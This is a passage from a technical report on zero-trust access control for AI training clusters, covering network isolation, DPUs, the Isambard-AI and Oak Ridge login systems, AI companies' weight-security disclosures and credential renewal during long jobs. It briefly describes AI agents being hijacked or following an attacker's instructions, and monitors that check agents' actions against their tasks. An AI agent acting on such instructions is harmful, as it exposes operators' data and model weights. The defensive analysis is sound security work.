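The driver checks the user only in the fourth step. Friese and colleagues explain that programs then communicate without further authentication. But administrators can configure the switches to drop any packet unless the cards at both ends belong to the numbered network. The number covers the whole job, so all the job's nodes share one implicit trust zone.

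Storage and NVLink can follow the same sequence. In the third step, the scheduler could configure a file server to let these two nodes mount the job's directory, and in the sixth it could withdraw that permission. For NVLink, NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* recommends that each job have its own instance of the service that shares GPU memory between servers.

Withdrawing rules takes care, because a card occasionally needs several minutes to finish its network operations. Flux keeps trying to delete the entry for up to five minutes and then takes the node out of service. It has already released the number by then, but it assigns numbers in order, so one of the 64,512 could be reused within five minutes only if the cluster started about 215 jobs per second. Friese and colleagues instead hold each number back for 30 seconds after release and give leftover programs at most that long to stop.

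Administrators also have to turn off Slingshot's default entry, which lets programs without a number of their own use two numbers that all users share. One user can then inject messages into another's job.

Rules of this kind slow communication very little because the card does no extra work per message. Friese and colleagues found that their version changed throughput and latency by less than 1%, within normal variation. The median delay before a job started rose by 3.5% when they submitted jobs in a steady stream and by 1.6% when they submitted 500 at once. They tested on two nodes, too few to reveal the kind of start-up fault that appeared in Lablup's cluster only at 60 nodes.

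### When the attacker has root

In the Flux sequence, the scheduler makes the rule, but a script on the node installs it. An attacker with root on that node could presumably create an entry for another job's number the same way, and only a switch that gets its membership list from somewhere else would block the resulting messages. The attacker could also delete firewall rules, replace drivers and falsify the logs that would reveal the change. Any check that runs under the node's operating system is vulnerable to this, however well it is written.

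Running programs in containers doesn't remove the problem. Friese and colleagues identify a job by its container's network namespace, a label that a user can't change from inside the container but can change after escaping it and gaining root on the node. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, notes that Wiz Research disclosed a critical flaw allowing this kind of escape in NVIDIA's container software in 2025.

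A DPU moves enforcement off the node's processor and operating system. The operator manages the DPU over a connection that the node doesn't control. If the operator has also disabled the node's access to the DPU's settings, someone with root on the node can send any traffic to the DPU but can't change its filtering rules.

NVIDIA's Infra Controller (NICo), which cloud providers can use to rent out whole servers, works on this principle. According to NVIDIA's *Operational Principles*, it never relies on software in the server's operating system for security or isolation. Instead, according to NVIDIA's *DPU Configuration*, a program on the DPU requests its current configuration from a central controller, by default about every 10 seconds. The program applies any changes, tests the connection and reports the version number of the configuration now in force. The controller doesn't treat a rule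 as applied until it receives this report. A server without a DPU lacks this protection, and NVIDIA's *Flat VPCs and Zero-DPU Hosts* tells operators to isolate it through their own network.

DPUs can protect storage credentials too. Under Newburn's proposal to authorize file access from the scheduler's records, the DPU, not the node, holds the credentials and uses them to connect to the file server. Someone with root on the node could still read any file the current job can access, because the DPU would pass those requests on. They could not copy the credentials for use elsewhere or request files as a user whose job is on another node.

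A DPU can't detect a false gradient, and without help from the node it can't identify which of the node's programs sent a packet. The DPU is also another computer that an attacker might take over, and it has more control over the network than the node it guards. An attacker who controls the central controller could rewrite the rules on every DPU in the cluster.

NVIDIA's documentation shows that a DPU used to enforce access rules must itself be secured. Before it accepts rules, the DPU needs a certificate to recognize the real controller. By default, a new DPU downloads that certificate over unauthenticated connections, so an attacker on the provisioning network could substitute another certificate and pose as the controller. Operators can avoid the download by building the certificate into the DPU's software or supplying it by another route. NVIDIA warns that a built-in certificate helps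 only if the DPU also verifies its software at start-up, because otherwise an attacker could replace both.

Attestation lets an operator check the DPU itself. NVIDIA's *Release Notes Change Log History* describes automated access to reference measurements for BlueField, NVIDIA's line of DPUs, so an operator can compare a card's firmware with the version NVIDIA intended. The operator must still trust NVIDIA to publish correct measurements and sound firmware.

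### BlueField-4 and Scale-In

Until recently, a DPU typically guarded only part of a GPU server's traffic. Cloud providers used BlueField DPUs for "north-south" traffic, which runs between a cluster and the outside world, including the cluster's storage. Gradients are "east-west" traffic, which runs between nodes, and they traveled through separate, faster network cards configured by the server's own software.

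NVIDIA's answer is BlueField Astra, which it announced at the CES trade show in January 2026 for Vera Rubin NVL72, its rack-sized AI computer. Each server has a BlueField-4 DPU with dedicated links to the ConnectX-9 cards that carry east-west traffic. NVIDIA says the DPU configures those cards, which enforce the rules in hardware. Customers can use the cards to move data but can't manage them, even with full control of the server. This would close the gap in the Flux sequence, where a script on the node configures the card.

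The division of work also solves a bandwidth problem. BlueField-4 can process 800 gigabits per second, but each server in this rack also has four east-west paths of 1.6 terabits per second each. Together these total 7.2 terabits per second, 89% of which never passes through the DPU. The DPU distributes rules to the ConnectX-9 cards, which apply them, much as NIST separates the policy administrator from the enforcement point.

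Scale-In, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026, is a design for the north-south side. It combines BlueField-4, NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches and the company's DPU software, DOCA. NVIDIA assigns security to three parts of DOCA: Flow applies packet rules, Vault controls access to files, and Argus looks for signs of an attack on the server. Scale-In by itself therefore governs logins, storage and outside connections. Applying the same policy to gradients requires Astra.

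Some of this software was available before BlueField-4. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* lists firmware for BlueField-3 alongside improvements to Flow and Argus, including adjustments to Argus for clusters that run Slurm. In January 2026, NVIDIA said it had validated products from nine companies for a server design with BlueField, including security software from Check Point and Palo Alto Networks.

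The newer functions are less proven. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a live demonstration in August in which a BlueField-4 monitored all the ConnectX-9 cards in a Vera Rubin system and the traffic across them. The demonstration is good evidence that the links work, but it did not test whether an attacker with root could bypass the rules. NVIDIA (2026) announced Vault on May 31 and expected its partners' storage systems in the second half of the year, but cautioned that it offers many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis". NVIDIA scheduled DOCA 3.6 for October, and the release notes that preceded that version cover firmware for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 but not BlueField-4.

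NVIDIA's performance figures are equally hard to assess. In its May announcement, the company promises threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than existing products that need no software agent on the server, but it doesn't name those products or describe a test. NVIDIA has since added functions for AI agents. According to *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026), these include Sentry, introduced in September, which monitors AI agents from outside the server and enforces rules in hardware.

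### Where the policy decision point should sit

The decision point belongs outside the nodes whose access it controls, in what NIST calls the management zone of a supercomputer. Using the scheduler is simplest, but it accepts input from every user, and an attacker who took it over would then control every access rule. Operators can reduce this risk with a separate policy service that the scheduler queries before each launch. If storage servers and key brokers (services that release decryption keys) accept only that service's signed approvals, an attacker who hijacks the scheduler can waste computing time but can't open another project's data through the scheduler alone. The operator then has one more critical service to maintain.

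In a rented cluster, both the provider and the customer need to make access decisions. NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries* explains that NICo assigns servers to customers and isolates each customer's network, while the customer's own Slurm or Kubernetes installation schedules jobs. A provider can't let one customer's scheduler write rules for another's nodes, so the provider's controller has to set limits on each customer's access, which the customer's scheduler may only tighten. Because NICo's rules separate customers rather than jobs, a company that trains several models on its rented servers has to connect its scheduler to network and storage rules itself.

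Wherever the decision point is, the enforcement points need local copies of its rules, because checking with it for every packet would take too long. Those copies can temporarily differ from the current policy. On InfiniBand, for example, NICo compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default and corrects any differences. If someone with access to the fabric manager adds a node to the wrong partition, the change may last for up to a minute. Periodic correction is therefore better at catching mistakes than at preventing theft, since a 400-gigabit port can carry 3 terabytes in a minute, more than twice the size of a Solar Open checkpoint.

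### Whether to stop or continue when decisions are unavailable

A component fails closed if it refuses access when it can't get a decision, and fails open if it allows access anyway. In a training cluster, the better choice depends on whether the job has already started.

New jobs should fail closed, since this usually only delays them. Flux stops a job if it can't reserve a network number or create the entries on the cards. In the Kubernetes design by Friese and colleagues, a container that requests its own network can't start without one.

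Stopping a running job wastes much more GPU time. In Lablup's cluster, a job that stopped at a random moment would lose about 67 minutes of work on average and then spend 25 minutes reading data from storage. With 480 GPUs, even a one-second outage of the policy engine would waste about 730 GPU-hours if it stopped the job. Stopping jobs whenever the policy engine fails would also give attackers an easy way to halt the whole cluster by overloading that one service.

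Running jobs should therefore continue under the last rules that the decision point approved. This is a limited form of failing open, because the jobs gain no new access. NVIDIA takes this approach with DPUs, which keep their last configuration if they temporarily can't reach the controller. But if the controller responds that it has no record of a DPU, the DPU isolates its server.

Running training jobs also depend on new launches, however, because every hardware failure leads to one. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure during an hour-long outage of the policy engine is about 28%. If launches fail closed, the job then can't restart. Operators can run several copies of the engine, or approve the spare nodes along with the original allocation so that replacing a broken node needs no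 new decision.

If a DPU keeps enforcing cached rules after losing contact with its controller, an attacker who blocks that connection can delay the order to cut off a hijacked node. The operator needs a limit on how long cached rules remain valid and a second way to isolate a node, such as turning off its switch ports.

Withdrawal should also fail closed, so that nobody else gets the node until every component has confirmed that the old rules are gone. When a customer returns a server, NICo normally waits for the server's DPU to confirm the change of network. According to NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*, a failed drive erasure or an unfinished InfiniBand cleanup also keeps the server out of the pool. If an administrator forces the deletion, however, NICo by default doesn't wait for the DPU, which may still be forwarding the previous customer's traffic.

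## Zero trust in use at Isambard-AI, Oak Ridge and AI companies

Public supercomputing centers have described their access controls in more detail than AI companies have, so they provide the best evidence of how operators apply zero trust to real clusters. Isambard-AI in Bristol built its login system around zero trust from the start. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is adding a gateway that lets programs access machines people have traditionally reached by SSH. Both check requests closely before they reach the scheduler, but neither describes similar checks between the nodes of a running job.

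### A researcher's path into Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is a British national supercomputer with 5,448 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines a processor and a GPU. Its users include university researchers, companies and the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* describes the access system as it stood in 2024, when only the first 168 superchips were running. A small team built the system in less than six months. They put the login services in a public cloud, physically separate from the computer, and added a separate security zone to the four zones in NIST's model.

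A researcher gets from a laptop to a running job as follows:

1. The head of a research project invites the researcher by email. Someone with a valid university login but no invitation can't register.
2. The researcher runs a small program on their laptop. It sends the public half of an SSH key to be signed and directs the researcher to a login page.
3. The researcher chooses their university. MyAccessID, a service run by the European research network organization GÉANT, passes them to the university's own login system, so Isambard-AI never holds their password.
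4. An identity broker receives the confirmed identity and asks the project portal which projects the researcher belongs to and what role they have.
5. A certificate authority signs the key. The resulting SSH certificate lists the researcher's accounts and soon expires.
6. The researcher connects to a login node through a jump host, a locked-down machine that only relays SSH connections.
7. The researcher submits a job, and Slurm starts it on the compute nodes.

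The system requires MFA, but the paper specifies a hardware key only for administrators and doesn't name the researchers' second factor. The security of researchers' logins depends heavily on their universities, and the federation that links university login systems has few ways to control how carefully each university verifies its members. The paper lists this as a main challenge for supercomputing centers. One benefit of relying on universities is that researchers who leave theirs lose access to Isambard-AI without staff in Bristol having to track departures. People outside the federation, such as vendors and government staff, use accounts that the Isambard team manages.

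Each researcher gets a separate Linux account for every project. Someone who works on two projects has two user IDs, so ordinary file permissions can stop a program in one project from reading the other's data. The role granted at login can therefore also limit data access inside the cluster. This protection is only as strong as the file system's method of verifying user IDs, which the paper doesn't describe.

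The researcher's laptop gets less scrutiny than it would at Google. The paper quotes NIST's tenet that access should depend partly on the state of the requesting device, but none of its examples checks for missing patches or malware. Malware on the laptop could use the researcher's key and certificate until the certificate expired.

Researchers can also use Jupyter notebooks in a browser. Each request for a notebook session carries a time-limited token. A program on the login node checks the token with the identity broker before starting the session on a compute node. In September 2024, 45 trainees at a conference ran notebooks this way at the same time. That was a useful trial of the login system, but too small to show how it would handle thousands of users.

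On either route, the checks on individual requests stop at the login node. The paper describes no further proof of identity between a job's nodes once Slurm has started the job. It states that all data flowing through the design is encrypted, but later says that supercomputers have not yet widely adopted encryption for their fast networks and parallel file systems, because of concerns about performance and function. The first statement must therefore refer to login, web and administrative traffic. In 2024, the team was still working on encryption and on separating users inside the supercomputer.

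### An administrator's path

About 20 administrators, all from the same university center, reach the cluster by a separate route. Each has an account with a public cloud provider's identity service, protected by a hardware key, and at least one person confirms the administrator's identity before the account is set up. When an administrator logs in, the identity broker issues a time-limited administrator token, which gives access to a private encrypted network built with Tailscale, a commercial tool. From there, the administrator connects through a second jump host to the cluster's management node, which admits only people on its own list.

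No account has administrator rights everywhere, so a stolen token for one service doesn't open the others. Misuse is also harder to hide because the university's central IT department, which is separate from the Isambard team, manages the programs that forward logs, and the security company NCC Group monitors the logs around the clock. People outside the team can operate "kill switches" that cut off a flagged user, all SSH access or the administrators' network. As with any login gateway, cutting off access wouldn't stop jobs already submitted.

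Administrators gain broad trust once they reach the management node. Someone who controls that node can presumably change the software on many compute nodes at once, and each node would accept the change. The extra layers in front of the management node also have a drawback. According to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, the zones can be confusing and will become harder to manage as the center adds services and users.

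### What had changed by 2026

Isambard-AI's second phase added 1,320 nodes to the original 42, according to the slides for *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*. More people also began using the access system. On the national portal alone, which covers Isambard-AI and other British machines, Alam (2026), in *AIRRPORT*, counted about 900 projects and 2,000 users since July 2025.

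The center has released its main access tools as open-source software. Clifton fetches a researcher's certificate, Conch is the certificate authority that signs it, and OpenPortal connects a project portal to a supercomputer. All three were in operation by February 2026. University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* reports that other organizations already use them. Another center can now copy this part of the design more easily than in 2024, when it would have had to build these tools itself.

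The portal now creates accounts, storage and permissions within seconds of a project's approval. Automation removes a source of delay and typing errors, but it makes the approval more important, because anyone who could forge one in the portal would get valid accounts that every later check would accept. The largest awards are up to a million GPU-hours, equal to all of Isambard-AI for about seven and a half days. Alam describes reviews by both the body that allocates computing time and the center that provides it, with records that auditors can inspect. These reduce the risk of a forged approval.

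Progress inside the machine is harder to establish. Alam says federated login and compliance checks for computing access are operational, while similar checks for sensitive data are still in progress. The software design includes a layer to isolate users from each other, but neither Alam nor the university reports whether the center has finished the encryption and separation work that was under way in 2024.

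### One request through Oak Ridge's service mesh

Oak Ridge's security rules were written for people logging in by SSH, but laboratory instruments and AI agents need to start jobs without a person logging in. *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (Etz, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which scientists at SLAC, a laboratory in California, wanted to analyze X-ray data at Oak Ridge while their experiment was still running. The solution let them pass MFA once and then give their software a token to use on their behalf.

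The Secure Scientific Service Mesh (S3M) turns this into a general service. It is a set of APIs in front of the computers of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), built on Istio, an open-source service mesh. Skluzacek, Prentice and colleagues (2025), in *Secure API-Driven Research Automation to Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, explain its checks, and OLCF's documentation adds the details of tokens and jobs. Suppose an instrument needs to start an analysis:

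1. A researcher logs in to OLCF's web portal, selects a project and creates a token with chosen permissions and an expiry time.
2. The instrument's software sends S3M a job request with the token attached. The connection to the gateway is encrypted.
3. S3M checks the identity behind the token, its project and its right to use the requested machine against OLCF's records. It rejects a request that fails before the request reaches any internal service.
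4. S3M passes an approved request to the service that handles computing jobs. Services inside the mesh communicate over mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates.
5. That service hands the job to Slurm.

S3M repeats these checks for every request, including requests to cancel a job or list the nodes. Only the page that shows which machines are available needs no token, according to OLCF's *API Reference*. S3M also limits how many requests a program can make and logs every request. Up to this point, the design closely follows NIST's model for cloud applications.

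The checks stop when Slurm accepts the job. Anyone allowed to submit jobs can put any commands in the request's script, as the examples in OLCF's *Compute* illustrate. S3M can refuse a submission or grant read-only access, but its documented permissions don't distinguish a harmless script from one that copies the project's data. The S3M sources also don't describe any encryption or authentication between the nodes that run the job.

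#### What a token allows

A token works for only one project. It can be limited to a single use or set to become valid later, according to OLCF's *Tokens*. A scientist could therefore prepare a token for next week's experiment, and a thief who stole it today could not yet use it. The example token in the documentation lasts 24 hours. Its permissions are not stored in the token, so a program has to request them from S3M.

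OLCF's token policy was marked as a draft as of its last update on August 15, 2025. Under OLCF's *Overview*, the person who creates a token is responsible for its use, including accidental misuse. Only project members with OLCF accounts may use the token, and they must revoke it immediately if it leaks. Any token can also be used to revoke itself, so software that detects a leak doesn't have to wait for a person. The documentation doesn't describe any way to tie a token to a particular machine, so a thief could apparently use it from elsewhere until someone revoked it or it expired.

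At Oak Ridge, jobs submitted through S3M run under an account shared by the whole project, as OLCF's *Get a Token* explains. Isambard-AI instead gives each person a separate account for each project. Oak Ridge's arrangement prevents a stolen token from opening the researcher's other projects. However, the operating system and file system can't use the user ID to tell two members' jobs apart, or to tell a researcher's job from an AI agent's. An investigator would have to match each job to a token using S3M's logs.

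#### Moving data past the gateway

Oak Ridge handles experimental data separately from job requests because sending all of it through the same checks would be slow. S3M can set up a message service on dedicated streaming nodes, which then carry the data. Etz and colleagues describe running a streaming node either as an application gateway, which parses the traffic it relays and gives better control, or as a router, which is faster but relies on firewall rules.

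### How far S3M has come toward Frontier

Frontier is Oak Ridge's best-known supercomputer, with 9,856 nodes of four GPUs each. In 2025, S3M served only internal users on a few smaller clusters, and Skluzacek and colleagues described extending it to Frontier as a future step.

By May 2026, OLCF accepted jobs through S3M on four machines: Defiant, Odo, Wombat and Quokka. Odo is the closest to Frontier, with the same architecture but only 32 nodes. OLCF's *Odo User Guide* places it in the "Open" security enclave, while Frontier is in the more restricted "Moderate" one. The hardware is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to accepting S3M jobs on Frontier. OLCF also described the whole S3M interface as an early release for testing that users should not rely on for production work.

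Users may also be able to submit jobs to Oak Ridge remotely through an API shared by several Energy Department centers. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) lists this option but doesn't name the machine. In May 2026, only people at the department's laboratories could log in to the shared system.

S3M's messaging service reached Frontier before its job service. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day plant experiment in which biologists asked questions of an AI agent in a cloud cluster run for the Genesis Mission. If an answer required new computation, the agent proposed a plan, asked the biologist to confirm it, and then sent it through S3M to a second agent on a Frontier login node. Both agents opened outgoing connections to the messaging service, so neither site had to accept new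 incoming ones.

S3M authenticated the messages in this system but not the jobs. The agent on the login node submitted work to the scheduler through a separate program, Parsl, so S3M could not block individual jobs. Someone who hijacked the cloud agent could have sent a plan over a valid connection, and the login-node agent would have needed its own rules to reject it.

The cloud side also has an implicit trust zone. Services there can reach the model catalog, the language models and the experimental data without separate credentials for each. Rosendo and colleagues present this as a convenience, but it also means that an attacker who takes over one service may be able to use the others. The experiment kept unusually complete records of each agent's decisions, its exchanges with language models and the jobs that followed. Recording these added less than 1% to the running time, so slowdown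 is a weak reason to leave AI agents unlogged, at least at this scale.

Frontier has another control that works at the job level. OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025) reports that any Frontier node can switch to a secure mode, in which a pre-job script connects it to a separate, protected file system. Oak Ridge can therefore run large sensitive jobs without setting aside a small cluster for them. This is a working example of a scheduler's allocation determining which storage a node can reach. The control separates jobs from one another, but the nodes within a job still trust each other.

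### What AI companies have published

AI companies train the most valuable models but have less reason to publish their defenses, because the details could help an attacker. Their public descriptions mostly list controls, without the step-by-step designs that Bristol and Oak Ridge provide.

OpenAI published one of the fuller accounts, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, in June 2024. It is now dated, but it shows how the company combined the usual parts of zero trust. Staff logged in through Microsoft's Entra ID, which assessed the risk of each new session. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud under Kubernetes, where rules limited what each program could do when it started. OpenAI blocked outgoing connections except to destinations it had approved. Some riskier tasks ran in gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the node's kernel.

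A service called AccessManager handled permissions. An employee who wanted to reach stored model weights needed approval from more than one person, and the permission lapsed after a set time unless someone renewed it. This was stricter than Isambard-AI's system in one respect, because a valid role wasn't enough to open the most sensitive storage. AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles, but people made the decisions.

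The checks that OpenAI described apply when a person opens a session or requests a resource, when a program starts, and to outbound traffic. The account doesn't explain how nodes in the same training job authenticate to each other. *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), an older OpenAI engineering post, describes containers in the same job communicating directly, using MPI over SSH. Trust between nodes therefore seems to have begun with membership of a job, though OpenAI may have changed this since.

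Anthropic described its controls in May 2025, when it activated the security standard it calls ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* mentions more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and a system that allows only authorized software on employees' devices. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights.

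A limit on outbound bandwidth slows a theft even when the defenders haven't recognized the thief. A model the size of Solar Open, with 102 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, occupies 204 gigabytes. A single 400-gigabit port could send that in about four seconds. Under an assumed limit of 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take four and a half hours, giving the defenders time to notice. Anthropic didn't publish its actual limit, and an attacker could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights.

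Anthropic's standard mainly addressed criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not cover sophisticated insiders. This gap is significant in a training cluster, because an administrator may already have root on the nodes. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts describe checks around the weights and at the points where data leaves, but neither explains how GPUs in the same job would authenticate each other.

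Google has published more about its general infrastructure than about the clusters that train its Gemini models. Its services have their own cryptographic identities and normally use them to authenticate and encrypt calls to one another. *TPU v4* (Jouppi and colleagues, 2023) describes a supercomputer with 4,096 of Google's AI chips. Optical switches use movable mirrors to connect groups of chips into "slices", and different customers can use separate slices with no path between them on that network. A program can't bypass this separation with a stolen memory key, because there is no connection to carry its request. Within a slice, the chips exchange data directly and so trust one another.

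Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, recommends stronger protection of weights as models become more dangerous. It sets security goals but doesn't explain how a cluster would meet them. Meta's papers on Llama 3 and on clusters of 100,000 GPUs describe networks and failures in detail but contain little about who can access the machines.

These company documents don't specify how many people have root on training nodes, whether schedulers share one key across a cluster, or whether gradients are encrypted on the fabric. They also don't specify how long temporary permissions last or include test results that would let an outsider judge the controls. A company may have good answers and keep them private, but its published controls are then evidence only about the route into the cluster. An outsider has to assume that the nodes in a job trust one another until the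 company provides evidence that they don't.

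## Verifying and revoking access during jobs that run for weeks

A scheduler that approves a large training job may be granting a month of access. In that time, the engineer who submitted the job may leave the company, a credential may leak, a node's firmware may change, or the program may start doing something nobody authorized. NIST's tenets require authentication and authorization to continue after access begins. This is often called continuous verification, a phrase that can refer to four different checks.

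| What the operator checks | Example of a failure | How to check while the job runs | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is still entitled to access | The company dismisses the engineer | The company's user directory notifies the scheduler of changes | Give the job a new owner, or save and stop it |
| The credential is still valid | A certificate expires or a thief copies it | Software on the node renews it in the background | Retry a failed renewal; revoke a stolen credential |
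| The machine is still in its approved state | Someone changes a node's firmware | The node sends signed measurements to a server | Replace the node |
| The program is still behaving as authorized | An AI agent follows an attacker's instructions | A monitor compares its actions with its task | Restrict or stop the program |

Passing one check is weak evidence that a job would pass the others. A dismissed employee's job may have valid credentials, approved nodes and a harmless program, while a hijacked agent may belong to an employee in good standing. The checks can run on a node's main processor, its network card or another server, so none of them has to pause the GPUs, but the operator's response to a failed check can disrupt the job.

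### Giving the job its own identity

A Slurm job can outlast the login token used to submit it. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, part of Slurm's documentation, describes signed tokens that expire after 30 minutes by default. Once a job is in the queue, the outside system that authenticated the user is no longer involved, and the job runs with the user's permissions until it ends. A thief could therefore submit jobs with a stolen token only until it expires, but those jobs could keep running afterward.

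A job can even run independently of the company's user directory. SchedMD's *nss_slurm* describes an optional plugin that sends the user's account details to the nodes when a job step starts and keeps a copy there. Programs in the job look up the user in this copy, so deleting the account from the directory may not affect those programs.

This arrangement keeps jobs running, but under the name of a person whom nobody verifies again. A safer design gives the job its own identity and records who is responsible for it. That identity allows only what the training run needs, such as reading one dataset and writing to one checkpoint directory. The engineer's login can then expire every evening, although NIST's draft overlay allows sessions with no fixed end. A colleague can also take responsibility for the job without restarting it.

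SPIFFE, an open standard for program identities, offers one way to build this. Its main implementation, SPIRE, runs an agent on each node. The agent first proves the node's identity to a central server. When a program on the node requests an identity, the agent checks it against registered descriptions and issues a certificate if it matches one. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a component that uses Slurm job information for this check, so an operator can register an identity for a particular job instead of a user. The agent still depends on the node's operating system, so someone with root access could take the identity of any program on that node.

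### Renewing credentials without a person

Kerberos tickets are awkward for long jobs because they were designed for people who can type a password. According to TU Delft's *Kerberos*, a guide for users of the Dutch university's cluster, a ticket lasts up to 10 hours and can be renewed without a password for up to seven days. A 30-day job would therefore need at least four new password logins after it started.

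Slurm sites often automate the renewals with a tool called AUKS. Slides from the OpenAFS Workshop (2024) describe AUKS as a central service that stores one ticket per user, a program that renews the stored tickets, and a Slurm plugin that fetches them for jobs. An operator who removes a user's stored ticket therefore cuts off new tickets for all of that person's jobs, including any that a colleague still needs.

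Automatic renewal ends after seven days unless the user supplies a keytab, a file containing a long-term key derived from their password. With a keytab, renewal at TU Delft works until the user changes their password, which they must do at least every six months. PSI, a Swiss research institute, shows users how to get tickets from a keytab inside a Slurm job and recommends a separate ticket store for each job. A thief who copies the keytab can also keep getting new tickets until the password changes.

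If renewal fails, TU Delft's file servers refuse access once the ticket expires, but the program keeps running. A training job might then compute for hours before failing to save its next checkpoint. The operator needs an alarm for failed renewals so that someone can fix the problem before the ticket expires.

SPIRE needs no password because it identifies programs instead of people. Its certificates last one hour by default, and its agent renews them halfway through their lifetime. A program using a certificate must load the new one without restarting, which some older software can't do.

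Renewing certificates doesn't by itself verify connections that are already open. TLS normally checks a certificate only when a connection starts, so a connection opened on the first day of a job can stay open after its certificate expires. The expiry ends a node's access only if another component enforces it. For example, a storage server could regularly close old connections, or a DPU could block a node whose certificate has expired.

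### What one wrong refusal costs

A 30-day job on 2,048 nodes, each renewing a one-hour credential every hour, needs 2,048 × 24 × 30 = 1,474,560 renewals, or about 0.57 per second. Issuing them is easy, since SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default limit of 500 signatures per second for each network address, almost 900 times the rate the whole job needs. Renewing halfway through each credential's lifetime would double the total to about 2.9 million, or 1.1 per second.

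Starting many nodes at once can cause more trouble than renewing their certificates does. By default, SPIRE limits each network address to one attempt per second to prove a node's identity. If a load balancer makes all 2,048 nodes appear to share an address, admitting them takes at least 34 minutes. SPIFFE describes a setting that avoids this delay by passing the nodes' real addresses to the SPIRE server.

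The larger risk is that the system wrongly refuses a renewal. Suppose this happens once per million renewals, and a DPU immediately blocks the affected node. Over 1,474,560 renewals, the expected number of stops is about 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 77%. Suppose also that the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. A stop at a random moment then delays the job by 25 minutes on average, 15 to repeat lost work and 10 to restart. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is about 6,800 GPU-hours per stop and 10,000 over the whole job.

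Real losses per stop vary widely around 25 minutes. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, uses Meta's figures for about 100,000 GPUs to calculate 16.7 minutes of repeated work in addition to a 10-minute stall. Salpekar and colleagues report losing only 3% to 5% of GPU time to recovery on about 32,000 GPUs. That works out to three to five minutes per stop at the Llama 3 failure rate, if failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. Lablup measured a mean of 0.98 hours of lost training across 23 abnormal stops, not counting the time to restart.

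A rate of one false refusal per million renewals would be tolerable. At the Llama 3 run's failure rate, faults would already interrupt the job about 230 times in 30 days, and false refusals would add less than 1% to that number. At one per 10,000 renewals, false refusals would cause about 147 stops and waste 8.5% of the job's GPU time. The one-per-million rate is an assumption, so before letting refusals stop jobs, an operator should measure the actual rate by running the renewal system for several weeks with enforcement turned off.

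#### Grace periods, draining and immediate termination

The operator can respond to a refusal in three main ways. A grace period lets the job continue while the node tries again. Draining lets the job save its next scheduled checkpoint and then stops it. Immediate termination stops the job without saving.

| Response | Cost if the refusal was wrong | Extra access if the refusal was right |
|---|---|---|
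| Grace period | None, if a retry succeeds in time | Up to 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate renewed halfway; longer if the operator allows it |
| Draining at the next checkpoint | 10 minutes, or about 2,700 GPU-hours | Up to 30 minutes |
| Immediate termination | 25 minutes on average, or about 6,800 GPU-hours | Seconds |

A grace period works best against random errors. By default, a SPIRE agent that can't synchronize with its server tries again after five seconds and then waits longer after each failure, up to four minutes. That allows about 15 retries in the half hour before a certificate expires. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, even one retry would make a false stop extremely unlikely.

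Retries don't help when every attempt fails for the same reason. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) warns that a server whose clock is a day off will issue certificates that all its peers reject. The article describes a two-server design that should keep service running if one server is lost, provided the two are kept physically separate. They could still fail together if both take the time from the same faulty source. The operator should therefore monitor the clocks and test changes to the access policy on a few idle nodes first.

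Longer grace periods protect against longer outages but give a thief more time. SPIRE can be set to renew certificates early enough to survive a server outage of at least 24 hours, but this guarantee requires certificates that last at least 36 hours. A thief who copied a 36-hour certificate and its private key could use them for up to a day and a half. Under the limit of 100 megabits per second assumed earlier for outgoing data, an attacker could copy out about a ninth of a model the size of Solar Open in half an hour, or the whole model five times in 24 hours. Grace periods should therefore apply when the server is unreachable or returns an error, but not when it reports that the credential has been revoked.

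Draining is useful when a job should stop but there is no sign of an attack, because stopping shortly after a checkpoint loses little training. Lablup reports that operators who did this lost three to six minutes, while unexpected failures later in the checkpoint interval caused losses of two to three hours.

The job may not have to run until its next scheduled checkpoint. SchedMD's *Slurm REST API* includes a command that can cancel a job or send it a signal, and a training program can respond to that signal by saving and exiting. The operator also needs a deadline for canceling the job, because a faulty or hijacked program may ignore the signal.

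In this example, immediate termination loses 15 more minutes of training than draining, or about 4,100 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $8,200, which is little compared with the value of a leading company's model. Credible evidence that someone is stealing the weights therefore justifies stopping the job at once. Because a single stop costs so little, the argument for a gentler response depends on how often the system raises false alarms.

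The enforcement point should notify the scheduler when it cuts off a node, no matter how the operator stops the job. *FFTrainer* reports that NCCL by default waits ten minutes before it gives up on a communication. If a DPU silently blocks one node, the other 2,047 may wait that long before the restart begins, wasting another 2,700 GPU-hours.

### Revoking access before a credential expires

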